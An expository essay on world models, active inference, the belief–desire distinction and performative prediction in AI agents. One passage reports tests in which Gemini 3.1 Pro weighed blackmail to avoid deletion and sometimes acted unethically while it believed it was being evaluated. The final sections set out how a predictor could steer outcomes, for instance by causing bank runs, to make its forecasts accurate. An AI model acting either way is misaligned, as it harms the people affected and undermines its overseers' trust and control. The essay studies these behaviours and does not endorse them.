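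The experimenter also has to know what the agent wants. An agent that believed A cured every bacterial infection, but valued curing those patients 10% less, would also switch at α = 0.4. Levine notes that the same behavior is consistent with many combinations of a model and a goal.

### Reaching many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can observe all of them and eventually reach any state from any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

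Suppose a robot can try a stiff latch that opens with probability 0.3. Over ten tries, it can meet its goal in either of two ways: the latch opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The experimenter designs the goal so that the robot's actions show which alternative it is pursuing. The chance of at most two openings is 0.38, and the chance of at most three is 0.65. A perfect agent therefore pursues "more than r" when r is 2 or less, and "at most r" when r is 3 or more. From this switch, the experimenter can infer that the median number of openings is 3 out of 10, which suggests a probability near 0.3. More tries make the estimate more precise.

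By repeating this for every state and action, an experimenter can recover the whole table of transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition with a probability of one half, this gives:

| Sub-goals in sequence (n) | Largest error if the agent always does as well as possible | Largest error if its success rate is at least a quarter of the best possible |
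|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The error bound is of order 1/√n, so making the goals about four times as long halves it. Even an agent that usually fails reveals an accurate model if its goals are long enough. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. With 201 sub-goals and a perfect agent, the estimate for a one-in-a-thousand accident could be off by 0.003, which is three times the accident's true probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions without having learned much about rare accidents.

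The theorem also does not cover agents that pursue only immediate results. If the robot has to open the door with its first action, it only needs to know which action is most likely to work. It will try the latch instead of the window whether their chances of success are 0.3 and 0.2 or 0.9 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot derive a useful bound on any transition probability from such an agent's choices.

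Richens and colleagues tested a version of their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to reach longer goals. This result is encouraging, but the environment was tiny compared with those language model agents work in. The proof also requires the agent to observe the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses this restriction.

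Reaching new goals in a fixed environment takes less causal knowledge than coping with changes to it. An agent could know exactly how likely each combination of air pressure and barometer reading is after each of its own actions, without knowing which of the two causes the other. It would need to know which causes which to predict what happens after someone else tampers with the barometer.

### What is extracted and what is stored

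Both theorems are about what an experimenter can work out from an agent's choices. They don't show how the agent stores this information, or whether it makes predictions when it acts. A nurse with a booklet that lists the better treatment for every possible mix of patients could pass the same tests as the agent in the example. The experimenter could then calculate the same cure rates from the nurse's choices, even if the nurse had never thought about cure rates.

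Whoever wrote the booklet needed to know which treatment was better in each case, and a training process needs some source of the same information. A booklet covering every long sequence of goals would also be impossibly large, so a compact agent that can reach many such goals probably stores what it knows more compactly, perhaps as something like a world model. The theorems don't prove this, and testing it requires looking inside the agent.

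Some of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for many things, and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a world model. The theorems show that capable agents have world models in this broad sense, but they don't establish whether those agents have one in the narrower sense of a component they consult before choosing.

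### Whether better prediction improves action

If capable agents need information about how the world responds to them, training an agent to predict might make it more capable. Several recent methods for training language model agents rely on this idea. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these methods work because they make agents' predictions more accurate.

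They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in a garbage can. During training, the model read a description of the situation and an action, then predicted the next observation. Che and colleagues trained separate copies with three kinds of reward:

- **True targets:** the model got a reward if its prediction was similar enough to what actually happened next.
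- **Mismatched targets:** it got a reward if its prediction was similar enough to an observation taken from elsewhere in the training data.
- **Random rewards:** a simulated coin toss decided whether it got a reward.

None of these rewards depended on completing a task. Each model then attempted every test task 64 times, choosing from a list of available actions at each step. Che and colleagues also used 1,200 new examples to measure how often each model correctly predicted the effect of an action.

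| Training | Success on one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 56.2% | 45.8% |
| True targets | 37.3% | 83.9% | 57.0% |
| Mismatched targets | 34.6% | 83.2% | 27.3% |
| Random rewards | 30.4% | 87.2% | 52.8% |

Training on true targets more than tripled the success rate on one attempt. Predictions also improved, but the other two conditions suggest that this was not the main cause. Training on mismatched targets raised the success rate almost as much, even though it made predictions far worse than before training, and training with random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain from true targets.

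Much of the improvement seems to come from more basic skills. The untrained model's commands failed to execute in 63% of steps, compared with 14% to 20% for the trained models. It also spent 25% of its steps in loops, compared with 2% to 3% for the trained models. In one example, a model trained on mismatched targets wrote that heating an apple in the microwave wouldn't work and mentioned the stove as an alternative. It then tried the microwave anyway and completed the task.

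True targets helped somewhat when the models had a list of actions. When the models had to write commands without a list, true targets gave the lowest success rate on one attempt, at 9.0%, compared with 14.5% for mismatched targets and 14.3% for random rewards. In another test, Che and colleagues shuffled the mismatched rewards among the model's predictions for the same situation. The model with shuffled rewards predicted better than the one with unshuffled rewards (49.6% compared with 27.3%) but succeeded less often on one attempt with a list (31.7% compared with 34.6%).

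These results don't contradict the theorems, which assume an agent is already competent at a wide range of tasks and show what can be inferred from its choices. The theorems don't imply that every improvement in prediction makes an agent more competent. Richens and Everitt do prove that a good causal model is enough to work out good policies, but those policies still have to be computed. A model can predict what will happen next without using its predictions to choose actions.

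The audit also differs from the theorems in that it scored the predictions a model wrote when asked, while the theorems recover probabilities from choices. Training on mismatched targets could have taught the model to write false predictions without removing what it knew about microwaves when it acted. Some evidence supports this. At 710 fixed points in ALFWorld tasks, models trained on true targets and models trained on mismatched targets differed greatly in how strongly they favored the true next observation over a false one, but they chose similar actions after reasoning.

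The results come from one small language model in simple simulated environments, with at most 30 steps per attempt. In ScienceWorld, a second text environment, the best of these models succeeded on fewer than 2% of single attempts, so the differences between models there are weak evidence. The confidence intervals for success rates come from resampling the tasks, not from repeating the training, so they don't measure how much the results might vary between training runs.

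The training also covered only one step at a time. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a one-step predictor from a simulator that can follow several possible plans into the future and compare them. The agents in the audit didn't have to make such comparisons, so the audit doesn't show how much accurate predictions would help an agent that did. Che and colleagues themselves cite a 2025 experiment by Gupta and others in which reinforcement learning produced larger gains after training to predict the true states of a Rubik's cube. Solving a cube takes a long series of exact moves, so knowing precisely what each move does may matter more for that task than for heating an apple.

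## Goals expressed as predictions

The agents in those experiments made predictions and then chose actions in a separate step. Some theories of the brain combine the two. According to predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the error in those predictions. It can revise a prediction or act to make it come true. Someone who expects to feel warm but feels cold can conclude that the room is cold or put on a sweater. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators turned this idea into a mathematical theory called active inference. If the theory is right, a goal is itself a kind of prediction, which seriously challenges the distinction between predicting and choosing.

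### Free energy and belief

An agent usually can't see the state of the world, z, and has to infer it from an observation, x. Bayes's rule gives the exact answer, p(z | x), but calculating it means adding up every possible state, which takes too long when there are many. In active inference, the agent picks a distribution q from a simpler family. It looks for the q with the lowest variational free energy:

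F(q, x) = KL(q ‖ p(z | x)) − log p(x)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the exact answer. The second is the agent's surprise, the log loss on what it observed. Levine notes that the agent can calculate F without knowing the exact answer, because F also equals the average of log q(z) − log p(x, z) under q.

Suppose someone goes to bed thinking that the chance of rain by morning is 0.6. The window will be wet with probability 0.9 if it rains and, because of a sprinkler, 0.2 if it doesn't. In the morning the window is wet. Keeping the belief at 0.6 gives a free energy of 0.71. Raising it to 0.87, the value given by Bayes's rule, lowers the free energy to 0.48. No belief can lower it further, because 0.48 is the surprise at seeing a wet window, −log 0.62.

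### Scoring a policy

A past observation is fixed, but future ones depend on what the agent does. To choose among policies, the agent needs a goal distribution g, which gives high probability to the observations it would like to receive. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) describes this as an attempt to do without the notion of reward. The agent prefers policies with low expected free energy, which for a single step is:

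G(π) = E[−log g(x)] − I(z; x)

The agent uses its world model to predict what it would observe under policy π. The goal term, E[−log g(x)], is how surprising those observations would be on average to someone who expected them to follow g. The information term, I(z; x), is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state z. In Levine's example, a creature's goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C. Cold is surprising under that distribution, so the creature puts on a coat.

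If we define utility as u(x) = log g(x), the goal term is negative expected utility, so minimizing it maximizes expected utility. We can also start from a utility and set g(x) = e^(u(x)) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) uses this step to turn maximizing expected return into minimizing a cross-entropy.

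For the first walker in the umbrella example, the utilities of 10, 5 and 0 give a goal distribution with 99.3% on being dry and unencumbered, 0.67% on being dry with an umbrella, and 0.005% on being wet. The expected surprise is 5.007 with the umbrella and 6.007 without it, so the walker takes the umbrella. The difference of 1 matches the difference in expected utility, which is 5 with the umbrella and 4 without it. The 99.3% is not a forecast, since the walker knows that the chance of staying dry without an umbrella is only 40%.

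The information term can change the choice. Suppose a diner's goal distribution assigns probability 0.8 to a good meal and 0.2 to a bad one. A familiar restaurant serves a good meal nine times out of ten, and the diner has nothing left to learn about its cook. A new restaurant is equally likely to have a cook who always succeeds or one who always fails, so one meal will show which cook it has.

| | Familiar restaurant | New restaurant |
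|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good meal | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Goal term | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Information term | 0 | 0.69 |
| Expected free energy | 0.36 | 0.22 |

Someone maximizing the expected utility of tonight's meal would go to the familiar restaurant, but the active inference agent goes to the new one. That choice makes sense if the diner will be in town for months, because finding a good cook would improve later meals. An expected-utility maximizer could reach the same conclusion by planning all those later meals. Levine describes the information term as a substitute for such planning that takes less computation. The term can also mislead the agent, which values information just as much when it is leaving town tomorrow and will never use what it learns.

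The information term also makes the scale of the utilities matter. Multiplying all of an expected-utility maximizer's utilities by ten doesn't change its choices. In the restaurant example, however, the agent tries the new place only if its goal distribution makes a good meal less than about 5.7 times as probable as a bad one. If the distribution gives a good meal a probability of 0.99 and a bad one 0.01, the agent goes to the familiar restaurant, although it still ranks a good meal above a bad one.

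### Inferring an action from success

Control as inference, a related method, also turns choosing into a calculation with probabilities. One adds to the world model an imaginary signal of success, whose probability given each outcome is proportional to e^u, and then infers which action was probably taken, given that the signal came on. *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020) points out that this method keeps the goals separate from the model of the environment, whereas active inference puts them into the agent's prior expectations. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) describes the active inference agent as having a "biased generative model".

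Conditioning on success can lead to a bad choice even when the model of the environment is accurate. Suppose the first walker starts out equally likely to take the umbrella or leave it. Conditioning on success raises the probability of having left it to 98%, even though taking it has the higher expected utility. It also changes the probability of dry weather, which is 40% in the forecast but over 99.9% among successful walks without an umbrella.

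*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) explains that plain inference can settle on lucky states that the policy cannot produce. The paper uses a correction that Lázaro-Gredilla and others proposed in 2024, which adds a term for the uncertainty of the action in each state. The corrected calculation maximizes expected reward, so the walker takes the umbrella. The paper also shows that planning by expected free energy needs both this correction and the terms that reward information. In three simulated grid worlds, the full method did better than versions missing either part.

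This matters for the challenge to the distinction because inferring what would accompany success is not enough to choose an action. To choose, an agent also has to treat its action, which it controls, differently from the weather, which it doesn't.

### The dark room

If an agent only wants to avoid surprise, it seems that it should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Suppose it can stay in the room, where it is certain to see darkness, or go into a street where it expects one of four sights with equal probability. Its expected surprise depends on which distribution one uses to measure it:

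| | Dark room | Street |
|---|---|---|
| Under the agent's own forecast | 0 | 1.39 |
| Under a goal distribution with 1% on darkness and 99% shared by the four sights | 4.61 | 1.40 |

If two agents make the same forecast, the one that minimizes surprise under that forecast stays in the room, while the one that minimizes surprise under this goal distribution leaves.

The information term alone doesn't solve the problem. If each sight in the street reveals a different hidden state, the agent expects 1.39 units of information there. Subtracting this from its surprise under its own forecast gives zero, the same as for the room, so the agent becomes indifferent between staying and leaving.

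Defenders of the theory usually answer that surprise is relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* calls the dark room a misunderstanding, because animals have prior expectations, some of them inherited, that make being shut in a dark room surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might expect to spend long periods in the dark. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith still objects that there is more to life than reducing surprise, and *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* also replies to him that surprise is relative to a model.

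This answer works only if the expectations don't adapt to experience. A prisoner who has spent a year in a dark cell correctly expects to wake up in darkness tomorrow, but still wants to get out. So the theory needs a distribution that changes with what the prisoner sees and another that stays fixed. It is natural to call the second one a desire, whatever its name in the theory.

### Has desire disappeared?

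Many philosophers of action hold, following David Hume, that a belief never motivates anyone without a desire. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum argue that predictive processing comes in two versions, and that only one conflicts with this view.

The "optimistic" version of the theory includes only predictions. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes then move the arm until the sensations match. Similarly, in hunger, the brain predicts a full stomach. These predictions have to persist despite contrary evidence, because otherwise the brain would remove the mismatch by accepting that the arm is down and the stomach is empty. The theory explains this persistence by giving the predictions high precision, a weight that determines how strongly a prediction resists such evidence.

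Colin Klein objected in 2020 that such predictions are too hard to revise to explain how people learn what to want. Take the prediction "When I'm thirsty, I drink water". Someone who learns that the water is contaminated has to give up this prediction. But if ordinary evidence could overturn it, so could a long spell of thirst without a drink, and then the person would stop looking for water. The prediction could include an exception for contaminated water, but people would need exceptions for practically every situation they might meet. If people have desires as well as predictions, they can come to prefer bottled drinks without changing what they believe about anything else.

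Andy Clark replied that a desire is a prediction of what one would observe if one acted, and that its precision determines how strongly it motivates. Junker and colleagues think this account relies too heavily on precision. Something has to raise the precision of the prediction "I'm drinking" when a person is thirsty and lower it when the water is bad. If the person's own sense of what is worth doing does this, the account reintroduces desire.

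The version based on expected free energy, which Junker and colleagues call the preference version, represents goals separately. In the usual implementation, table A gives the observations to expect in each state, table B gives how states change under each policy, and table C gives the preferred outcomes. Suppose an agent prefers seeing red but finds only blue wherever it goes. It updates table A to expect blue, while table C still lists red as the preferred outcome. The agent's beliefs have changed without changing its desires, which fits the Humean view that the two are distinct.

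A separate table isn't enough if the agent fills it in the same way as the others. In 2021, Sajid and others proposed that agents could learn their preferences by Bayesian updating on the outcomes they encounter. Junker and colleagues imagine a diner in an Italian village who orders at random, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that he must like it, and orders it for the rest of his life. In Sajid's simulations, an agent that ran into obstacles more often than it reached its goal learned to seek out the obstacles.

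Friston and some others have defended a "desert landscape" view, in which there are no goals or rewards, only systems that appear to predict their surroundings. A 2022 textbook by Parr and others also describes a preference as a belief about what the agent will do. *Active Inference* (2026), which applies the theory to AI systems, instead treats preferences as states distinct from beliefs and uses them to answer the desert landscape criticism. Junker and colleagues seem right that much of this dispute comes from the word "belief", which in this literature can mean any probability distribution. Whether or not table C is called a belief, it guides action and isn't revised to match when the agent observes something else.

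### What choices alone can't show

There is a more general reason to doubt that beliefs and desires are really separate. Expected utility multiplies each probability by a utility, so one can move some of the weight from one to the other without affecting the choice. Rosas and colleagues describe a way of doing this, known as a Jeffrey–Bolker rotation. For the first walker, one can multiply the probability of each outcome by 1 + u/10, rescale the probabilities for each act so that they add up to one, and divide each utility by the same 1 + u/10:

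| | Original walker | Rotated walker |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain with the umbrella | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of rain without it | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| Utility of dry and unencumbered | 10 | 5 |
| Utility of dry with the umbrella | 5 | 3.33 |
| Utility of wet | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility of taking it | 5 | 3.33 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 4 | 2.86 |

Both walkers take the umbrella, so someone who saw only their choices couldn't tell which had the accurate forecast and which was too hopeful about walking without an umbrella.

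Scoring the forecasts would distinguish the two walkers. If it rains on 60% of the days when they leave the umbrella at home, the original walker has an average log loss of 0.673 and the rotated walker 0.732, so the rotated walker should revise the forecast of 0.43. But the weather could not show that either walker was wrong to value staying dry as much as they do.

Predictions and goals therefore still differ in direction of fit, even when they share a formula. As with the shopper's and the detective's lists, the difference is in how an agent corrects a mismatch.

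### Language models as self-predictors

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a 2026 essay, applies similar ideas to AI. Its author thinks that language models are best seen as predictors throughout, with no utility or reward function behind their outputs. Through post-training and scaffolds, they learn that their outputs have effects, and they come to predict their own behavior as part of the world. The essay then defines actions and goals as kinds of belief:

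- An action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the predictor believes it.
- A goal is a belief that the predictor considers probable and that depends on its actions.

"I grab that glass of water" is an action, because the person grabs the glass whenever they believe they will. FixDT, the decision theory in which a robot's motor responds to the robot's prediction about it, treats actions the same way. The definition of a goal is newer. The table applies it to the essay's examples and adds another in the last row.

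| Belief | Probable? | Depends on one's actions? | Goal by the definition? | Goal in the ordinary sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I will be hydrated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The sun will rise | Yes | No | No | No |
| I will freeze | No | Yes | No | No |
| I will win an Olympic medal (a beginner) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| My running shoes will wear out | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The definition leaves out some goals and counts some results that aren't goals. The essay acknowledges the problem with the medal, which is that people often pursue things they don't expect to get. The shoes are an example of the opposite problem. A runner knows that training will wear them out, but isn't training for that purpose and would be pleased if they lasted. Without some way to tell which expected results a system is acting for, the definition counts every foreseen side effect as a goal.

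The definition of an action has a problem too. "I will be hydrated" also becomes more likely when the person believes it, so it would count as an action and not just as a result of one. In an appendix, the author restricts actions to the smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs that captures everything the predictor knows about how its beliefs move its body or other equipment. This separates drinking from being hydrated. It may not handle a nervous speaker who stammers because they expect to. The belief makes itself true through the same muscles as ordinary speech, but the speaker doesn't choose to stammer.

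The essay supports its view with tests by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized that a scenario was artificial, and it still behaved unethically in about a quarter of the cases where it thought it was being evaluated. In one case, it noted that blackmail material was available to an AI facing deletion and wrote, "This perfectly fits the scenario." How often it misbehaved depended on whether it took the situation for a puzzle, a simulation or a trap. The essay argues that a system with stable preferences wouldn't vary like this, whereas a predictor would continue whichever story seemed most coherent. That is a possible explanation, but someone who robs banks in video games and not in real life doesn't have unstable preferences. The results also fit a model that cares whether anybody could really get hurt.

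### Goals that start out improbable

To deal with the medal, the author suggests that a future Olympian has a "drive", a strong bias toward the belief "I will win an Olympic medal". Other beliefs, such as those about diet and exercise, then adapt to fit it. Richard Ngo, who mentored the author, works through a smaller example in *agents as webs of beliefs*. A runner believes:

- P(win | train) = 0.36
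- P(win | don't train) = 0.04
- P(train) = 0.25

These imply a 0.12 chance of winning. Now suppose the runner represents the goal by fixing the chance of winning at 0.28. The beliefs are consistent again if the chance of training rises to 0.75, since 0.75 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.28. If the belief about training is self-fulfilling, the runner's optimism about winning is enough to make them more likely to train.

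Ngo sees two problems with this. First, someone who wants to win should be certain to train, and the 0.75 probability of training came only from the number chosen for the goal. Second, no amount of training can raise the chance of winning above 0.36, so a runner who fixes it at 0.9 has to change some other belief, for instance by exaggerating how much training helps. Most Olympians start with a very small chance of a medal, so treating the goal as a confident prediction would distort many of their beliefs.

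He proposes leaving the probability free and applying a small upward force, or drive, to it. The drive hardly moves the beliefs about how much training helps, because evidence constrains them. But it can push the belief that the runner will train close to 1, because whatever value that belief takes will turn out to be accurate. The chance of winning then rises to about 0.36. In the limit of an extremely weak drive, the runner trains without believing anything false.

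This is a much better account of long-term goals, since a beginner can have a drive toward a medal while putting the chance of winning one at 1%. It may also help with the running shoes, if no drive pulls toward their wearing out. But a drive isn't a prediction. It can't be scored for accuracy, and it shifts the runner's beliefs without being evidence for them. Ngo says that his picture unifies beliefs and goals, and that they differ only in degree except in the limit of weak drives. In that limit, the drives function just as desires do, and the beliefs follow the evidence again. Ngo's *On Goal-Models* also describes a goal as the same type of thing as a world model, but one that represents how an agent wants the world to be.

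Demski makes a similar point in *FixDT*, where he considers using the optimism of active inference to help a robot learn to use its motors. If the robot skews its own probabilities toward success, he doubts that they are still probabilities, because the robot is no longer trying to make them accurate. If the motor does the skewing instead, it needs information about which outcomes are better. The more of the skewing the motor does, the closer it comes to making the decision itself.

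### Reaching a target by correcting errors

The idea that a goal is a prediction the agent makes true leaves out that a goal can stay fixed when the evidence goes against it. Suppose someone leaves a window open all winter, so that a thermostat set to 20°C never gets the room above 12°C. A forecaster who had predicted 20°C would have lowered the figure within a week, but the thermostat keeps the heater on. When someone closes the window, the room warms up because the heater is running, not because 20°C has become a better prediction.

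Defenders of active inference can accept all of this. In their account of raising an arm, the prediction moves the arm only because reflexes respond to the difference between predicted and actual sensations. If a nerve block has cut off those reflexes, the arm will stay still however confidently the patient predicts the movement. Similarly, a self-predicting language model's belief that it will delete a file comes true only if a scaffold turns its output into a command. After a failed attempt, it will keep pursuing the deletion only if something in the model or the scaffold responds to the failure by trying again.

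## Predictions that change what they predict

A public forecast can affect what happens even if no scaffold acts on it, because the people who hear it may act on it themselves. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default on a loan, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely. Predictions can also prevent what they predict, as when a navigation app forecasts a traffic jam and so many drivers avoid the road that the jam never forms.

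The idea is older than machine learning. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) credits early work to the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1928, and the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) describes a 1968 experiment in which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at an elementary school that a test had identified the children who were about to make remarkable intellectual gains. They had actually picked about 20% of the children at random. Eight months later, those children's IQ scores had risen significantly more than the others'. Because the choice was random, the difference is evidence that the forecast itself had an effect. Later reviewers warned against overstating the size of such effects.

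### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a regulator publishes a probability p that a bank will fail this year. If p is below one half, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.30. If p is one half or more, many depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.95. Two forecasts, 0.30 and 0.95, are accurate once published, so both are fixed points.

The two forecasts get different scores. The expected squared error of an accurate forecast of probability p is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5 and shrinks as the outcome becomes more certain. The last column of the table shows their scores on old records of similar banks, 30% of which failed without any public forecast.

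| Forecast | Chance of failure once announced | Expected squared error once announced | Squared error on old records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.6325 |

Suppose the regulator tests two forecasters on 100 banks each and keeps the one with the smaller error. The forecaster who always announces 0.30 will see about 30 banks fail, and the one who always announces 0.95 will see about 95 fail. The regulator will keep the second, whose forecasts caused about 65 more failures, even if neither forecaster wanted any bank to fail. Log loss gives the same ranking, with an expected penalty of 0.61 for the first forecaster and 0.20 for the second.

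Training on the old records gives no such reward, because those banks have already failed or survived. A forecast of 0.95 can't make their failures more common, so it is just a bad estimate.

Updating a forecast on new outcomes falls between these two cases. Suppose a program announces 0.30 and moves its forecast slightly toward each result. About 30% of the banks fail, so the forecast stays near 0.30. But if the program starts at 0.60, it will set off bank runs and then climb toward 0.95, with its errors shrinking along the way. Gradient descent on new data works similarly, because each step adjusts the forecast to better fit the outcomes that occurred, without considering which outcomes a different forecast would have caused.

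King and Mertens point out that self-fulfilling prophecies produce no error signal, so neither people nor machines detect the problem. More thorough accuracy checks don't necessarily help. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape the data while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. To see what is wrong with 0.95, someone has to ask what would have happened to the bank after a different forecast.

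### Stable and optimal forecasts

Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. They compare it to the result of an intervention that sets the parameters to θ. A model's performative risk is then its average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[loss of model θ], with the data drawn from D(θ)

This gives two standards for a good model. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that the first one brings about. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of any model. In the bank example, 0.30 and 0.95 are both stable, but only 0.95 is optimal.

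An optimal forecast can be inaccurate. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. With one choice of parameters, announcing a probability p of heads makes the true probability q = 0.7 + 0.25 × (p − 0.5). The expected squared error is then q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

| Announced chance of heads | True chance of heads | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.767 (stable) | 0.767 | 0.179 |
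| 0.9 (optimal) | 0.8 | 0.170 |

Exaggerating by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the error, but makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by about 0.019. So a forecaster who cares only about minimizing this error will announce a false forecast.

Retraining leads to the stable forecast instead. If the model first announces 0.5, heads comes up 70% of the time, so its next forecast is 0.7. That raises the true chance to 0.75, which becomes the next forecast, and later forecasts approach 0.767. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the data are not too sensitive to changes in the model. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close to each other.

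People often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold, which breaks the second condition. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the model predicts 90%, these patients get the care and 20% die. After retraining on those results, the model predicts 20%, the care stops, and 90% die. No prediction is accurate once the hospital has reacted to it, so retraining never converges.

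There is still a best-scoring forecast, exactly 70%, which is the highest figure that doesn't trigger extra care. Its expected squared error is 0.13, while any forecast that triggered the care would have an error above 0.41. The best-scoring forecast is therefore 20 points too low, and because the patients don't get the extra care, 90% of them die.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) noted that stable models can be far from optimal and developed ways to reduce performative risk directly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, calls the optimal model typically more desirable because it has the lowest loss. But the lowest loss makes a model more desirable only if the loss covers everything people care about. Minimizing squared error in the examples above would give 0.95 for the bank and 70% for the hospital.

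Optimality is also harder to verify than stability. Researchers can check that a model is stable using only the data it brings about, but to check that it is optimal, they must compare it with every other model, each evaluated on the data it would bring about. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records how people respond to many different models, so researchers test their methods on simulated reactions.

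Rodemann and colleagues study what a developer can learn from a sample when people react to the predictions. A company might test a navigation app in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, people in the sample react in ways that make the predictions look right, while the wider population's reactions make them wrong. Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on the resulting error and illustrate them with German employment records, where predictions of long-term unemployment help decide who gets job training. The guarantee that a job center's model will work elsewhere weakens as the center assigns more people to training.

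### From accuracy to steering

Some AI safety researchers worry that a powerful predictor would steer the world toward outcomes that are easy to predict. Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) made this argument well known in the field. Its characters discuss what could go wrong with a machine built only to minimize prediction error. One can set out the argument as follows:

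1. The system's predictions affect what they predict.
2. Some of these effects would make its predictions more accurate.
3. The process that produces the system favors predictors that benefit from such effects.
4. This process is able to find one.
5. So the system will make predictions that steer the world toward predictable outcomes.

The first premise holds for banks but not for tomorrow's weather. The second is usually true when the first is, because strictly proper scoring rules give accurate forecasts a better expected score when the outcome is more certain. Whether the fourth holds depends on how capable the system is and how large its effects are.

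The third premise is the doubtful one. It is false for training on fixed records, and mostly false for gradient descent on new data, which can drift into a bad fixed point but doesn't look for one. Hudson lists four ways in which a predictor could still come to exploit its influence:

- The model searches internally for the prediction with the best expected score.
- Something other than gradient descent selects among models, such as economic competition.
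- A model trained only on historical data generalizes to a setting where its predictions have effects.
- Developers build powerful models by some method that isn't based on gradients.

The regulator who kept the more accurate forecaster is an example of the second. The third is harder to assess because a model that estimates risk from the evidence and a model that looks for an announcement that will turn out accurate would give the same answers on old bank records. Their answers could differ once depositors hear them, but a developer can't tell from the records which model they have trained.

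Selection and search also produce different kinds of system. A forecaster who announces 0.95 out of habit would keep doing so if depositors stopped listening, just as the thermostat kept to its rule after someone rewired it. Selection favored the forecaster because of the bank runs, but the forecaster isn't choosing to cause them. A model that searched for the best-scoring announcement would switch to 0.30 once it learned that nobody was listening, so it would be an agent even though its only goal was accuracy.

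### Predictors that don't recognize themselves

One reply to the argument is that a predictor needn't have any special view of itself. *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) suggested that the predictor's world model might include a device that makes accurate predictions, but the predictor might not identify that device as itself. Similarly, a person studying neuroscience doesn't automatically understand brains just because they have one. A predictor like this wouldn't treat its next announcement as something to choose.

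In the comments, evhub objected that training favors simple models. A predictor that has to represent its own behavior would be simpler if it used one mechanism both to make predictions and to represent itself, rather than storing the same information twice. John_Maxwell answered that a model can reuse a mechanism without recognizing it as itself. This seems right, but a capable model might still make the connection, especially if its training text described how such models work.

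In a follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, John_Maxwell weakened his own reply by describing ways to arrive at a fixed point without self-awareness. Suppose a model is forecasting whether a bank will fail, and it treats a famous rating agency as always right. It drafts a story in which the agency announces a 60% risk, then calculates that this announcement would cause a run and make failure 95% likely. To keep the agency right, the model changes the announced risk to 95%. The announcement now matches the likelihood of failure, so the model has found a fixed point of the agency's forecast.

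Repeated use can have the same result. If people keep asking a system the same question, and it accounts for their reaction to its last answer, it may keep changing its answer until it reaches one that stays accurate. The post notes that two predictors that know nothing about themselves could do this together if each learned what the other had predicted. It also credits Demski with the point that a predictor might foresee the whole process and give the final answer immediately. This makes it hard to distinguish clearly between a system that explicitly searches for fixed points and one that merely ends up at them.

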